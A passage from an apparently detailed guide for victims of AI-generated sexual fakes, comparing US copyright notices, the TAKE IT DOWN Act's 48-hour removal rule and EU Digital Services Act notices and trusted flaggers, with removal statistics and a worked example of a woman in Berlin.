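The same group at Michigan had reached a much gloomier conclusion from real notices. For *A Law of One's Own*, Li and colleagues looked for notices about intimate images in Lumen, a Harvard archive of takedown requests that Google and other companies forward. They followed 1,564 notices with 70,502 web addresses for up to 61 days after the notice. Every day in August and September 2024, they checked whether the reported pages were still online and in Google's search results.

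| | Website that held the image | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gone within 48 hours | 4 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Gone within 61 days | 47 per cent | Nearly all |
| Median time | Over 61 days | Just over 11 days |

Most of the notices counted in the left-hand column had gone to Google, and the researchers had no record of whether the victims had also written to the websites. Some site owners may never have received a complaint, so the figures do not measure how often websites ignore notices.

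Almost all the notices came from performers whose paid content somebody had copied, and only 50 concerned private images. Google acted faster on those 50, delisting 58 per cent of their 3,483 web addresses within three days and 87 per cent within a week. With so few notices, one or two large ones could have shaped the result. The team found only a handful of complaints about deepfakes.

The group also identified the 13 sites that came up most often in complaints about private images over two years. Twelve were small by the standards of the adult industry, though each had at least 1.6 million visits a month. Ten offered a way to send a copyright notice, but the researchers could not tell whether anybody read the notices.

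The two studies suggest that the procedure works best against a large company that risks liability in an American court. For the smaller sites, delisting seems the more reliable result.

### What the victim reveals

X's copyright form requires the sender's full name, street address, email address, job title and employer. X passes the complaint on to the person who posted the image, and in the Michigan test the suspended accounts received it in full by email. If the uploader is a stalker or a former partner, he learns from it that the victim has found the fake and where she lives.

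The notice also has to identify her original photo. On X this means linking to it, which may lead the uploader to her account. Google sends many notices to Lumen, an archive that researchers and others can consult, so her complaint could end up there.

Sending the notice through an agent reduces the victim's exposure. Anyone with the copyright owner's authority can legally sign, so a lawyer or takedown company can send the notice with its own contact details. The agent should still ask what information the company receiving the notice will pass on, and keep the victim's name out of the description of the photo if possible. Paid services can be expensive, and some advertise heavily to people searching for free reporting forms.

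A valid notice also allows a copyright owner to ask a US court clerk for a subpoena that requires the company to identify the uploader. This report covers these subpoenas with the other ways of identifying a maker.

### Notices that silence lawful speech

The features that help victims also help people who want to suppress criticism. Section 512 protects a company from claims over anything it removes in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful, so deleting is safer when the company is in doubt. In the Michigan test, X removed 25 images and suspended five accounts after receiving notices from invented people with randomly generated addresses. A politician who wanted to remove an embarrassing photo, or a company that disliked a review containing its product pictures, might have got the same result.

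US law permits some unauthorised copying as fair use, particularly for criticism, comment and news reporting. A satirist who alters a politician's official portrait may have a good defence. But the counter-notice takes at least ten business days to restore the post, by which time the election or the news story may be over. It also requires an anonymous critic to give his real name and address to the person he criticised. The penalty for false notices applies only if the sender knew the notice was false, and the critic has to pay for a lawsuit to enforce it.

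Copyright scholars also worry that stretching copyright law to protect privacy will distort it. The Michigan researchers share some of that concern and conclude that victims need a separate law. Until that law works, they would keep the DMCA available.

### The woman in Berlin

Suppose she recognises the face in the sexual video from a selfie she posted on Instagram two years ago, because the expression, earrings and light all match. She took the selfie herself, so she owns the copyright in it, but the body and the rest of the video come from somebody else's film.

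This is the uncertain case in the ownership table. If her selfie is plainly visible in the video, she can say in good faith that the video adapts it without permission. If the face only resembles hers in a general way, she should not send a copyright notice. Any notice she sends should describe the selfie as her work and the video as the copy, and never claim that she owns the video.

She doesn't need to send a copyright notice for any of the 25 copies on US-run platforms that have already come down under the platforms' own rules. For the rest, the US 48-hour rule is probably the better first choice because it doesn't depend on who took the photo. A copyright notice makes sense as a second attempt, especially where the platform has rejected or ignored the first.

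She or her lawyer can look up each of the 12 pornographic sites in the Copyright Office's directory. A registered agent suggests that the owner cares at least a little about American law. If a site has no agent, a delisting notice to Google is probably more useful. She can still send a notice if a site's servers are outside the US, and some other countries have similar systems. If she knows which film the maker used, she can also write to its producer.

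She has no copyright in the advert's cloned voice, because she never recorded the words it speaks. If the advert also shows one of her selfies, she can send a notice about the picture, and the platform may remove the whole advert.

She should have her lawyer sign every notice and give the law office's address. If a counter-notice arrives, she will have to decide quickly whether to pay for a US lawsuit or let the deadline pass and rely on another ground. She should keep the counter-notice either way, because it may be the first document that names the uploader.

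## Requesting removal under the US 48-hour rule

Since 19 May 2026, the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required many websites and apps to delete a sexual fake within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They do not need to own a copyright or have an account with the service, and nothing in the law requires them to be American. The Act also made it a federal crime to publish such images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duty to remove them, and federal prosecutors handle the crime.

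The FTC also runs TakeItDown.ftc.gov, a website for complaints about platforms. Neither that site nor NCMEC's Take It Down service deletes images, so the victim has to send her request to the platform.

### The crime of publishing

The criminal part of the Act took effect in May 2025, a year before the platforms' duty to remove images. It covers real intimate images and "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images made or altered with software, including AI, that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

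If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly published it online without her consent, and that he meant to harm her or did harm her. Psychological and reputational harm both count. The crime does not cover matters of public concern, or anything she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime under this Act, but making one and keeping it is not.

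The first person convicted was James Strahler of Ohio, who harassed several women with real and AI-generated images. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. Most of that sentence must reflect his other crimes, since the Justice Department says he also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two more men, who allegedly posted thousands of sexual fakes of celebrities, politicians and people they knew.

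The criminal provision seems to protect foreign victims too. US authorities used the Act to seize the domains CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, and the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* lists royalty and the first ladies of several countries among the women shown. An uploader who lives abroad is harder to prosecute, because his country would normally have to extradite him.

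A court must order a convicted offender to compensate the victim, but it does not have to find and delete the copies that other people hold. A victim who wants the fake removed should therefore not wait for a prosecution.

### Which services have to act

The Act's 48-hour rule applies to "covered platforms". These are websites, apps and other online services that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for what their users post or regularly publish or host non-consensual intimate images as part of their business. The second condition is aimed at sites that specialise in such images, including those where the operator chooses all the content.

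The Act excludes internet access providers and email. It also excludes sites that mainly publish content they select themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section, unless they regularly carry non-consensual intimate images.

Search engines do not clearly fit the definition, because they are not mainly forums for users' posts, but Google offers a removal form for its search results. It is also unclear when the Act covers a company that only rents server space to a website.

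The image has to be nude or sexual. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that the definition excludes pictures in bikinis or lingerie, and therefore many of the fakes that people made with Grok in early 2026. Platforms and victims could also disagree about crude fakes, because the criminal part of the law covers only forgeries that look real and the removal part does not repeat that condition.

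### What to put in the request

A valid request is a written message with four parts:

- the signature of the depicted person, or of somebody she has authorised (an electronic signature is enough)
- enough information for the platform to find the image, which in practice means the exact web address
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any facts that help the platform to check this
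- contact details for her or her representative

A request could read:

> I am the person whose face appears in the video at [web address]. The video is a fake that shows me in a sexual act that never took place. I did not consent to its publication, and I make this statement in good faith. Please remove the video and all identical copies under section 3 of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. You can contact me at [email address].

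Unlike a copyright notice, the request needs no sworn statement, and it does not matter who took the original photo. The Act does not require an identity document either.

The Act neither requires nor forbids the platform to pass the request to the uploader. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, advises platforms to tell both sides what they decided. As with a copyright notice, a victim who fears the uploader should have a lawyer or a support organisation sign for her. Parents or guardians can sign for a child.

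Victims should be careful with paid helpers. Pfefferkorn expects the Act to create a growing market for companies that send requests for victims. The FTC (2026) announced in October that it had sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" service, accusing it of falsely promising to identify and stop blackmailers. A court has temporarily halted the business. Platforms' own forms are free, and the request is short enough for most people to write themselves.

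### The 48 hours and the duty to remove copies

The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible", and no later than 48 hours after it receives a valid request. The Act makes no exception for weekends or holidays. But the deadline applies only to requests sent through the platform's process for removals under the Act. If the victim has only used the ordinary "report this post" menu, the platform could argue that the 48 hours never began, so she should also send a separate request under the Act.

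Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC tells companies that victims do not have to report duplicates. Orrick points out that nobody knows yet what counts as reasonable. A cropped, re-edited or newly generated version is arguably not identical, so it is safer to list every URL the victim knows of and at least one example of each version.

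The Act does not clearly require platforms to block an image if someone uploads it again after removal. The FTC only asks them to consider using hashes to catch re-uploads, and to share those hashes with StopNCII or, for images of minors, with NCMEC. SWGfL welcomes the Act as real progress in *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force* (2026), but calls it "primarily reactive" for this reason.

The FTC advises platforms to give each request an identifying number and to tell the victim whether they removed the image and, if not, why. The Act requires neither, so a missing number is not necessarily a violation.

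A platform is not liable for deleting an image in good faith if it was apparent from the circumstances that the image was published unlawfully, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. This protection does not cover a decision to leave an image up.

### Victims and companies outside the United States

Any "identifiable individual" may send a request. The Act defines this as a person who appears, in whole or in part, in an intimate image that shows their face, likeness or other distinguishing feature. The definition contains no citizenship or residence requirement. It also fits face swaps, where only the face belongs to the victim.

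A platform could still object that US courts presume a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. This argument looks weak when a victim in Berlin writes to a company in California, because the company decides in the US whether to delete the image. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

The forms may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Some are open only to Americans or to residents of particular states, as Meta's special deepfake form was in June 2026. A victim excluded by such a form should not invent an American address. She can send the same four-part request to the platform's legal or privacy contact and explain why she couldn't use the form. She could then argue that the platform has broken the Act by not offering its process to every depicted person.

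The rule does not exempt foreign companies, because the definition of a covered platform depends on what the service does, not on where its owner is registered. But the FTC has the same jurisdiction under the rule as under the FTC Act, which covers foreign commerce only if it causes, or is likely to cause, reasonably foreseeable injury in the US, or involves significant conduct there.

If a Croatian website publishes a fake of a woman in Ohio, the injury is plainly in the US. If the woman is in Berlin, the FTC would probably have to rely on the site's American users, its use of American servers, or the harm it has done to American women.

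Even if the FTC has jurisdiction over a foreign operator, it may struggle to collect a fine, because courts generally do not enforce another country's fines. A fine therefore means little to an operator with no money or suppliers in the US. It is a more serious threat to a foreign company with American staff, advertisers or app-store listings.

The Act doesn't specify whether removal has to be worldwide. It requires the platform to "remove" the image, without limiting this to American viewers. The clause that protects platforms mentions "disabling of access to, or removal of" material, which suggests that Congress saw the two as different. On that reading, geo-blocking would not be enough. A platform might argue that an American law cannot require it to hide content from viewers in Canada. This probably matters little in practice, since most large platforms ban non-consensual intimate images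 under their own rules and would delete them everywhere.

### Finding the right form

Platforms must give clear and conspicuous notice of the removal process in plain language. The FTC expects them to make the process easy for victims without an account too. In the survey of 16 services mentioned earlier, Indicator checked the forms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. Apple had no dedicated form, and four other services, including Bluesky, Roblox and Twitch, had no form that worked without logging in. Roblox and another of the four promised such a form from 19 May.

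The forms that did exist were in very different places:

| Service | Where Indicator found the option in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| X | "Private or non consensual content", then an option that names the Take It Down Act |
| Instagram | A small note at the bottom of the reporting screen, about reports "in the US", which leads to a form outside the app |
| TikTok | An online form, with no dedicated option in the app |
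| YouTube | A separate form for the Act, with no option in the app |
| Google Search | "Nudity or sexual material", then an option for content that falsely shows the person in a sexual act |
| Bluesky | "Adult content", then "Adult deepfake content", for logged-in users only |
| Snapchat | No option in the app that mentions deepfakes |

When people search the web for a platform's removal form, adverts for paid services can push it down the results, according to a review by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, cited by Indicator. Some of these services do not specialise in sexual fakes.

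Some of these forms have probably changed since. Nobody seems to have tested since May whether platforms meet the deadline. That is a serious gap, because X also had a nudity form in 2024 and removed nothing that the Michigan researchers reported through it.

### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies to remind them of their duties. The FTC's published list of recipients includes Meta, X, TikTok and Reddit, as well as Apple, the dating company Bumble and the photo service SmugMug.

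On 20 May, the day after the deadline, the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools and appeared to have no process for removal requests. It asked each company to reply within 48 hours and said its letter was not a formal determination that the recipient had broken the law. The agency did not publish the companies' names, so the public cannot easily check whether they complied.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so a platform that left one image up for 30 days after the deadline could in theory owe almost $1.6 million. But the penalty applies only if a platform fails to "reasonably comply" with the 48-hour rule, so one late removal by a platform that normally meets the deadline might not qualify. Any penalty goes to the US government, not the victim.

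Victims can report a platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if it misses the deadline or has no process for requesting removal. The form asks for the platform's name, the image's location and what happened when the victim asked for its removal. According to the FTC, one report can cover up to five images on the same platform. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), an FTC alert from September, repeats this advice. The FTC cannot delete anything itself, but complaints may help it decide which companies to investigate.

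As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have announced a case against any platform under the Act or published the number of complaints it has received. In *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (Axios, 2026), Omny Miranda Martone of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, an American advocacy group, says a site specialising in sexual deepfakes would be the kind of target that spurs the agency to act. Six months is not long for a federal investigation, so the lack of cases doesn't prove that the FTC has lost interest, but platforms have not yet seen anyone penalised for ignoring a request.

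### Objections to the Act

Most critics accept that victims need a fast way to remove images, but their main complaint is that the Act makes it too easy to remove other things. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

The Act has no counter-notice process, so an uploader whose lawful post is removed has no legal right to appeal or to have it restored. It also sets no penalty for a dishonest request. Platforms risk a large fine if they delay, but are protected if they delete in good faith. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that this leads to a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries most about its effect on trans people, sex workers who post their own pictures, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

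There are good reasons not to copy the copyright procedure, under which a sexual fake can return unless the victim quickly goes to court. The Act also covers a much narrower range of material than copyright does. A satirical video of a clothed politician is not an intimate image, so a platform can reject a removal request without breaking the law, though a cautious company might delete the video anyway.

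Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The platform could keep the image offline while a person reviews the uploader's appeal, and Congress could penalise requests that the sender knows to be false. The Act already allows platforms to offer appeals. Pfefferkorn also wants platforms to publish how many requests they receive and reject, and how many decisions they later reverse. The Act does not require this, and without those figures nobody can tell whether false requests are common.

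The FTC lists messaging services among the platforms that the Act may cover, and the Act contains no exception for end-to-end encryption, where the company cannot read what its users send. Some opponents fear that the duty to find copies will push companies to weaken encryption. Companies have a reasonable defence, since the Act requires only reasonable efforts to remove "known" copies. But this also limits how much the Act protects victims. Indicator notes that many sexual fakes circulate in private groups and disappearing messages, where the depicted person may never see them and so cannot identify them in a request.

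The Act also gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests. Only the FTC can enforce the rule, and Pfefferkorn expects it to go easier on companies close to the administration, particularly X. The argument for leaving enforcement to one agency is that thousands of private lawsuits would push platforms to delete even more lawful posts, but this argument is weaker if the agency does not act.

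Supporters of the Act are also campaigning for the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue the people who distribute sexual fakes of them. In *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), NCOSE, an American group opposed to sexual exploitation, presents the bill as the next step. As NCOSE describes it, the bill targets perpetrators, so it would not help someone whose complaint is that a platform missed the deadline.

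### The woman in Berlin

Suppose reports under the platforms' own rules have removed 16 of the 25 copies on US-run platforms. The other nine are on three platforms and include three versions of the video. For each platform, she prepares one request under the Act, lists the web address of every copy there, and asks her lawyer to sign it. If she sends the requests at 10 a.m. Berlin time on Monday, the deadline is 10 a.m. on Wednesday.

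On Wednesday she checks each URL while logged out, and asks her cousin in Toronto to do the same. If the video is gone in Berlin but still plays in Toronto, the platform has probably geo-blocked it. Her lawyer can reply that the Act requires removal. If a platform has done nothing, she reports it to the FTC and attaches the date, time and text of her request. She loses nothing by complaining from Germany, but she should start the EU procedures without waiting for an answer.

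The 12 pornographic sites probably count as covered platforms too, because either users upload the videos or the sites regularly publish such material. She can send each site a request through her lawyer, who should not give them her home address. If a site has no removal process, that is a separate ground for a complaint to the FTC. A quick result is unlikely from operators who are anonymous and outside the US.

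The three copies on the Chinese app are harder to get removed. The Act may cover a version of the app that serves American users, but the FTC has little practical power over the version that operates only in China. The advert contains no intimate image, so the Act does not cover it.

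## Sending a notice under EU law, alone or through a trusted flagger

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires companies that store users' content to accept and answer notices about illegal material. A victim can send a notice directly or through a trusted flagger, an organisation certified by an EU country's regulator. Online platforms must give trusted flaggers' notices priority. The DSA covers every kind of illegal content, so it can help with false adverts and impostor accounts as well as sexual fakes. But it sets no deadline in hours, and a platform that accepts the notice may hide the fake in only one country.

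### Which services have to accept a notice

The DSA applies to services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters, if they have a "substantial connection" to the EU. A service has this connection if the company has an office in the EU, if the service has many users in an EU country relative to its population, or if it targets an EU country. Signs of targeting include an app in the national app store, local advertising, and customer service in the local language. The DSA does not cover a website merely because Europeans can open it.

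The big American platforms clearly fall under these rules. A pornographic site run from Asia would too if it had a German menu and German adverts. A small English-language site with few European visitors might not. A victim who can't tell whether a site is covered should send the notice anyway, because it's free.

Every hosting provider covered by the DSA has to accept notices, even one that only rents out server space. Online platforms have further duties, such as giving priority to notices from trusted flaggers. Most platforms with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of up to €10 million are exempt from these duties, and some pornographic sites may be small enough to be exempt.

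Other sites ignore the law. Some platforms, often pornographic ones, have no reporting form, according to *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual trusted flagger report of HateAid, a Berlin non-profit that supports victims of online abuse. In those cases, HateAid says it emails the operator named on the site or, if nobody is named, writes to the hosting provider.

### National law decides what is illegal

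The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. It does not itself ban sexual fakes, so the sender of a notice has to explain which law the fake breaks. A fake that is illegal in one member state may be legal in another.

Germany's bill against sexual fakes is still a draft, so a German victim has to use older laws. HateAid based 93 of its notices in 2025 on the right to one's own image, which generally requires consent before anyone publishes a person's picture. It based another 75 on a criminal provision about images that violate a person's privacy, but that provision fits real intimate photos more easily than AI fakes.

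The DSA lets "any individual or entity" send a notice, so the sender does not have to live in the EU. A woman in Toronto could report a fake as illegal under German law. Her case would be easier to explain if the uploader or many of the viewers were in Germany, since the platform might otherwise question why German law should protect her.

### What to put in the notice

Article 16 of the DSA lists four elements:

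- an explanation of why the content is illegal
- the exact web address, and anything else the platform needs to find the content
- the sender's name and email address, which she may leave out if the content appears to involve the sexual abuse of a child
- a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete

The explanation matters more in an EU notice than in a request under the US 48-hour rule. A notice counts as giving the company knowledge of the content if a careful company could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. The company can then lose its protection from liability if it does not act quickly. It can't tell from a realistic video alone that the video is fake or that the woman in it objects, so she has to state both.

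She may not have much space. On the forms that HateAid used, TikTok allowed 200 characters for the legal basis and 400 for the explanation. X allowed 1,000 for everything, and YouTube allowed 1,000 for the law but only 200 for the reason why the content broke it. HateAid had some notices returned undecided by a platform with such a limit, which in some cases complained that the reasons were unclear. The following text fits into 400 characters:

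> I am the woman whose face appears in this video. It is an AI fake of a sexual act that never took place, and I did not consent to it. German law requires my consent before anyone publishes my likeness (KunstUrhG, sections 22 and 33). The video also breaks your own rules on intimate images, so please delete it worldwide.

The last sentence is meant to discourage the platform from blocking the video only in Germany. The victim should also look for the form for reporting illegal content, since the ordinary reporting menu may lead only to a check against the platform's own rules.

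### What the platform owes in return

If the sender gives an email address, the company must confirm that it has received her notice. It must then decide without undue delay, tell her the result and explain how she can challenge it, for example through an internal complaint. It must also tell her if it used automated tools to decide.

If the company removes or blocks the post, it must also give the uploader reasons. It may reveal who sent the notice only if strictly necessary. That protects a victim better than the US copyright procedure does, although an uploader who knows her may guess that she sent it.

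Ordinary users often wait a long time for a decision. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, summarises the organisation digiQ's monitoring of how large platforms dealt with illegal hate speech in Slovakia. Platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal content that digiQ reported through special channels for expert organisations. When digiQ used the ordinary Article 16 procedure, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a notice. TikTok took only half an hour, but left nearly 80 per cent of the content online.

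These results cover hate speech, not AI fakes. Moderators need context to judge whether a remark is illegal hate speech, whereas most platforms ban non-consensual sexual images outright, so the removal rate for sexual fakes is probably higher. Still, the 41-day wait shows that this procedure can be slow, which matters most for a victim who relies on it alone.

### Who can be a trusted flagger

Under Article 22 of the DSA, an organisation applies for trusted flagger status to the regulator in its own country. It must show that it has expertise in finding and reporting illegal content, is independent of online platforms, and works carefully and objectively. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year. The regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends too many inaccurate or poorly explained notices.

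A trusted flagger is certified only for particular subjects. The German regulator certified HateAid in June 2025, after eight months, for seven areas that include non-consensual behaviour, pornographic content, and fraud. HateAid reports content in German or English, and a lawyer first checks that it breaks German law. Platforms do not have to give priority to HateAid's notices on subjects outside those areas, such as cruelty to animals.

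A trusted flagger cannot delete anything, because the platform still decides. It reports only public content, so HateAid cannot act on posts in private chats, private profiles or closed groups, even if somebody tells it about them. The victim, or a group member who can see the post, would have to report it.

The third limit is that only online platforms have to give trusted flaggers priority. If HateAid writes to a company that rents server space to a pornographic site, that company doesn't have to handle the notice ahead of others. Search engines don't have to prioritize flaggers' notices either.

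The European Commission publishes a list of trusted flaggers with their contact details. It had 46 entries in October 2025, and regulators had added ten more by the time the interview study described below was written. Some work on counterfeit goods or consumer law, and some do not help individuals. A victim should look for one that covers intimate images, knows the law she wants to use, and accepts reports from the public.

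Victims outside the EU can also ask a trusted flagger for help, since the DSA does not limit flaggers to helping victims in their own country. According to Better Internet for Kids, an EU website on online safety, hotlines noticed a rise in reports from abroad after they became trusted flaggers. A flagger can still turn people away for lack of staff.

### HateAid's results in 2025

Between 2 June and 31 December 2025, HateAid sent 420 notices. Platforms removed 271 of the reported items, or 64.5 per cent. They refused 28 and replied that they could not decide about 14. They gave no decision on the other 107, about a quarter of the total, even though the DSA requires one and HateAid is entitled to priority. Some percentages in HateAid's report are inconsistent, but these four counts add up to 420.

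Facebook removed 172 of 182 items, X removed 48 of 73, and TikTok removed 10 of 14. Facebook dealt with 73 per cent of its notices in under 24 hours. But 144 of the notices to Facebook concerned insults, so its results show very little about how it treats AI fakes.

The figures for pornographic sites are the most relevant to sexual fakes, because HateAid's notices to those sites concerned either sexual deepfakes or real intimate images. HateAid sent 103 notices, and the sites answered 16 and confirmed 15 removals. HateAid doesn't give separate figures for deepfakes.

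Fifteen may be too low because HateAid counted only removals that a platform confirmed, and a site may have deleted some of the other items without replying. Platforms other than the pornographic sites removed 256 of 317 items.

### Removal worldwide or only in Germany

HateAid complained only about breaches of German law. Most platforms nevertheless seem to have checked the reported content against their own rules too, and these were the basis for most removals. As a result, 203 of the 271 items came down worldwide, but most of those were on Facebook:

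| Result of HateAid's notices | Facebook | All other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted worldwide under the platform's rules | 169 | 34 | 203 |
| Blocked in Germany only | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Removed, but the extent was unclear | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Total removed | 172 | 99 | 271 |

The overall figure of 75 per cent worldwide is therefore a poor guide to platforms other than Facebook. Those platforms more often blocked an item only in Germany than deleted it everywhere. TikTok told HateAid that it also checks notices against its own rules, but it blocked all ten items only in Germany.

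The DSA does not require a platform to delete content in countries where it is lawful. A victim can ask for worldwide removal under the platform's own rules, but she would probably need a court order with effect abroad to force it.

### Point de Contact's results in France

The French association Point de Contact became a trusted flagger in March 2025. According to its *Rapport de Transparence 2025*, its notices led to the removal of 28,800 of 29,640 items that year, or 97 per cent. This is far higher than HateAid's result, but 26,543 of the notices went to the French hosting company OVHcloud, and almost all of those concerned sexual images of children on one site. Without OVHcloud, the removal rate was 73 per cent.

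For non-consensual intimate images it was 64 per cent, as INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) notes. INHOPE is an international network of hotlines against child abuse material. Adding up the tables in the French report shows where the other 36 per cent stayed online:

| Who received the notice | Intimate images reported | No longer accessible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
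| Online platforms | 61 | 57 | 93% |
| French hosting and internet providers | 123 | 119 | 97% |
| Providers elsewhere in the EU | 482 | 400 | 83% |
| Providers outside the EU | 817 | 371 | 45% |
| Total | 1,483 | 947 | 64% |

Point de Contact blames low removal rates on services that do not cooperate or that interpret the law differently. For intimate images, the table suggests that non-cooperation matters more, since most of the providers outside the EU that left images online did not reply at all.

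Location also only partly explains whether a provider removes images. Colocatel, which the report lists as a non-EU provider, removed all 129 intimate images that Point de Contact reported, while Ava Host, another non-EU provider, removed none of 70. Four companies accounted for 289 of the 446 images that stayed online outside the EU, so it helps to find out who hosts a site before writing to it.

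Many providers removed images without saying so. Colocatel confirmed only one of its 129 removals. A victim who hears nothing should open the link again before concluding that her notice failed.

The French figures do not separate AI fakes from real images. Point de Contact also counts an item as removed if people in France can no longer open it, so some items may still be visible in other countries.

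The association wants EU law to require priority treatment from hosting providers, internet providers and search engines as well. Only 23 per cent of its notices to companies other than OVHcloud went to online platforms, so the priority rule did not apply to most of those notices. The change might get faster responses from companies that already cooperate, but it would probably do little about a host that ignores every notice, because such a host faces no penalty.

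### Money, workload and awkward forms

Certification as a trusted flagger brings obligations but no money. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) draws on interviews with eight people from seven trusted flaggers, most of which probably took place in November 2025. One organisation spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another interviewee knew of organisations that did not apply because they would not be paid.

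After sending a notice, staff have to save the evidence, log the time of each reply, check whether the content has gone, and write the annual report. Several interviewees did this on top of their normal jobs.

Platforms made reporting more work. Meta's portal accepted only 20 web addresses per report. Another accepted ten and sent a link that expired after an hour. One organisation had to register with a personal phone number, but its staff had already used theirs for private accounts. Some platforms asked for more information and then stopped answering.

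One interviewee believed platforms make the process difficult on purpose, because removals cost them revenue. That is possible, but the procedures were also new, and the researchers did not interview any platforms or regulators. The researchers conclude that trusted flagger status makes platforms act faster and more often. Interviews with seven volunteer organisations are weak evidence for this, but the digiQ figures also support it.

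Staff shortages affect victims directly. Point de Contact had four lawyers for 122,317 reports in 2025, and they processed 79,691, about 20,000 each. The association gives priority to serious cases and vulnerable victims. It proposes an EU fund for trusted flaggers, which DSA fines could help finance.

### Objections about censorship

Some legal scholars worry that trusted flaggers will cause platforms to delete too much. A platform may find it easier to comply with a notice from an officially certified expert than to dispute it, even if the post is lawful. Sekwenz and colleagues also cite a warning about "censorship-by-proxy", where a public authority becomes a flagger and gets speech removed without going to court. This could happen, since the DSA itself suggests police reporting units and Europol, the EU's police agency, as possible flaggers.

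Supporters reply that a flagger only requests removal, and the platform decides. Platforms refused 28 of HateAid's notices, 14 of them on X. This low number could mean that HateAid's notices were careful or that the platforms did not look closely. The uploader must receive reasons, can contest the removal for little or no money, and can go to court. These safeguards are useful, but they come after the post is removed.

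The objection is more convincing for insults than for sexual fakes. About half of HateAid's notices concerned insults, which are a crime in Germany but often lawful in the United States. A platform that deletes an insult worldwide is deleting speech that many of its users have a right to publish at home, though it does so under its own rules and the DSA does not require worldwide deletion. Removing sexual fakes is much less controversial because US law also requires it.

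Critics in the US also argue that the DSA gives European governments too much power to define illegal speech and forces American companies to follow European standards, as Fortune (2025) reports. The US government acted on this view on 23 December 2025, when the State Department barred five people from entering the country, including HateAid's managing directors, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg. The department accused the five of leading efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship* (2025). HateAid (2025) confirmed the bans and called them an act of repression.

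In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington found that the wider visa policy behind the bans was unconstitutional because it punished people for their views, Techdirt reported. The judge declined to review the bans on individuals. Those bans do not affect HateAid's certificate, which comes from the German regulator, and platforms must still give HateAid's notices priority. But the dispute may discourage other organisations from applying for trusted flagger status, especially if their staff need to travel to the US.

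### The woman in Berlin

Suppose her requests under the 48-hour rule removed six of the nine copies still on US-run platforms, and the last three are different versions of the video, all on one platform.

She could send the EU notices herself, but HateAid is in her city, knows German law and is certified to report this kind of content. She gives it her log and asks it to report the three copies and the 12 pornographic sites, for a total of 15 notices. HateAid could report the advert too, because its certificate also covers fraud.

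In HateAid's figures, 15 of 103 notices led to a confirmed removal. At that rate, roughly two of the 12 sites would confirm that they have deleted the video. If five of the sites use hosting providers elsewhere in the EU and seven use providers outside it, the French removal rates of 83 and 45 per cent suggest roughly seven removals. However, the French count includes unconfirmed removals. Many of the French notices also went to hosting providers rather than site owners, so she should ask HateAid to write to the hosts as well.

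Suppose two of the sites delete the video. Of the three remaining copies, the platform deletes one worldwide, blocks another only in Germany, and refuses to remove the third because it does not recognise her face in that version.

By this point, reports under the platforms' own rules, US requests and EU notices have removed 25 of the 40 copies everywhere, 23 from the US-run platforms and two from pornographic sites. Of the 15 that remain, ten are on pornographic sites, three are on the Chinese app, one is visible only outside Germany, and one is still visible everywhere because the platform refused her notice. She should save the refusal and the date she received it, because she will need both to contest the decision.

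## Contesting a refusal or silence in the EU

Victims can contest a refusal under EU law, and a platform that never answers a notice is breaking the law. The Council of the European Union's text of the DSA gives victims four ways to respond. Data protection law adds a fifth, which also applies to small sites that don't have to offer a complaint system.

| Route | Who may use it | Cost | Time limit | Does the result bind the platform? |
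|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Whoever sent the notice | Free | At least six months from the day the platform announces its decision | The platform itself decides |
| Dispute body (Article 21) | Whoever sent the notice | Free or a nominal fee | The body has 90 days, or up to 180 in very complex cases | No |
| Complaint to the regulator (Article 53) | Users of the service, or an organisation acting for them | The DSA mentions no fee | None in the DSA | An order does, but many complaints may not lead to one |
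| Compensation (Article 54) | Users of the service | Court and lawyers' fees | Set by national law | Yes, if a court awards it |
| Data protection complaint | The depicted person | Free | The authority must report on progress within three months | An order does |

The last two DSA routes are for "recipients of the service". According to the DSA Observatory's *The Out-of-court Settlement Mechanism under the DSA*, a recipient is anyone who uses a service, particularly to look for information or publish it. A victim without an account can argue that she used the service when she opened the page to check the fake.

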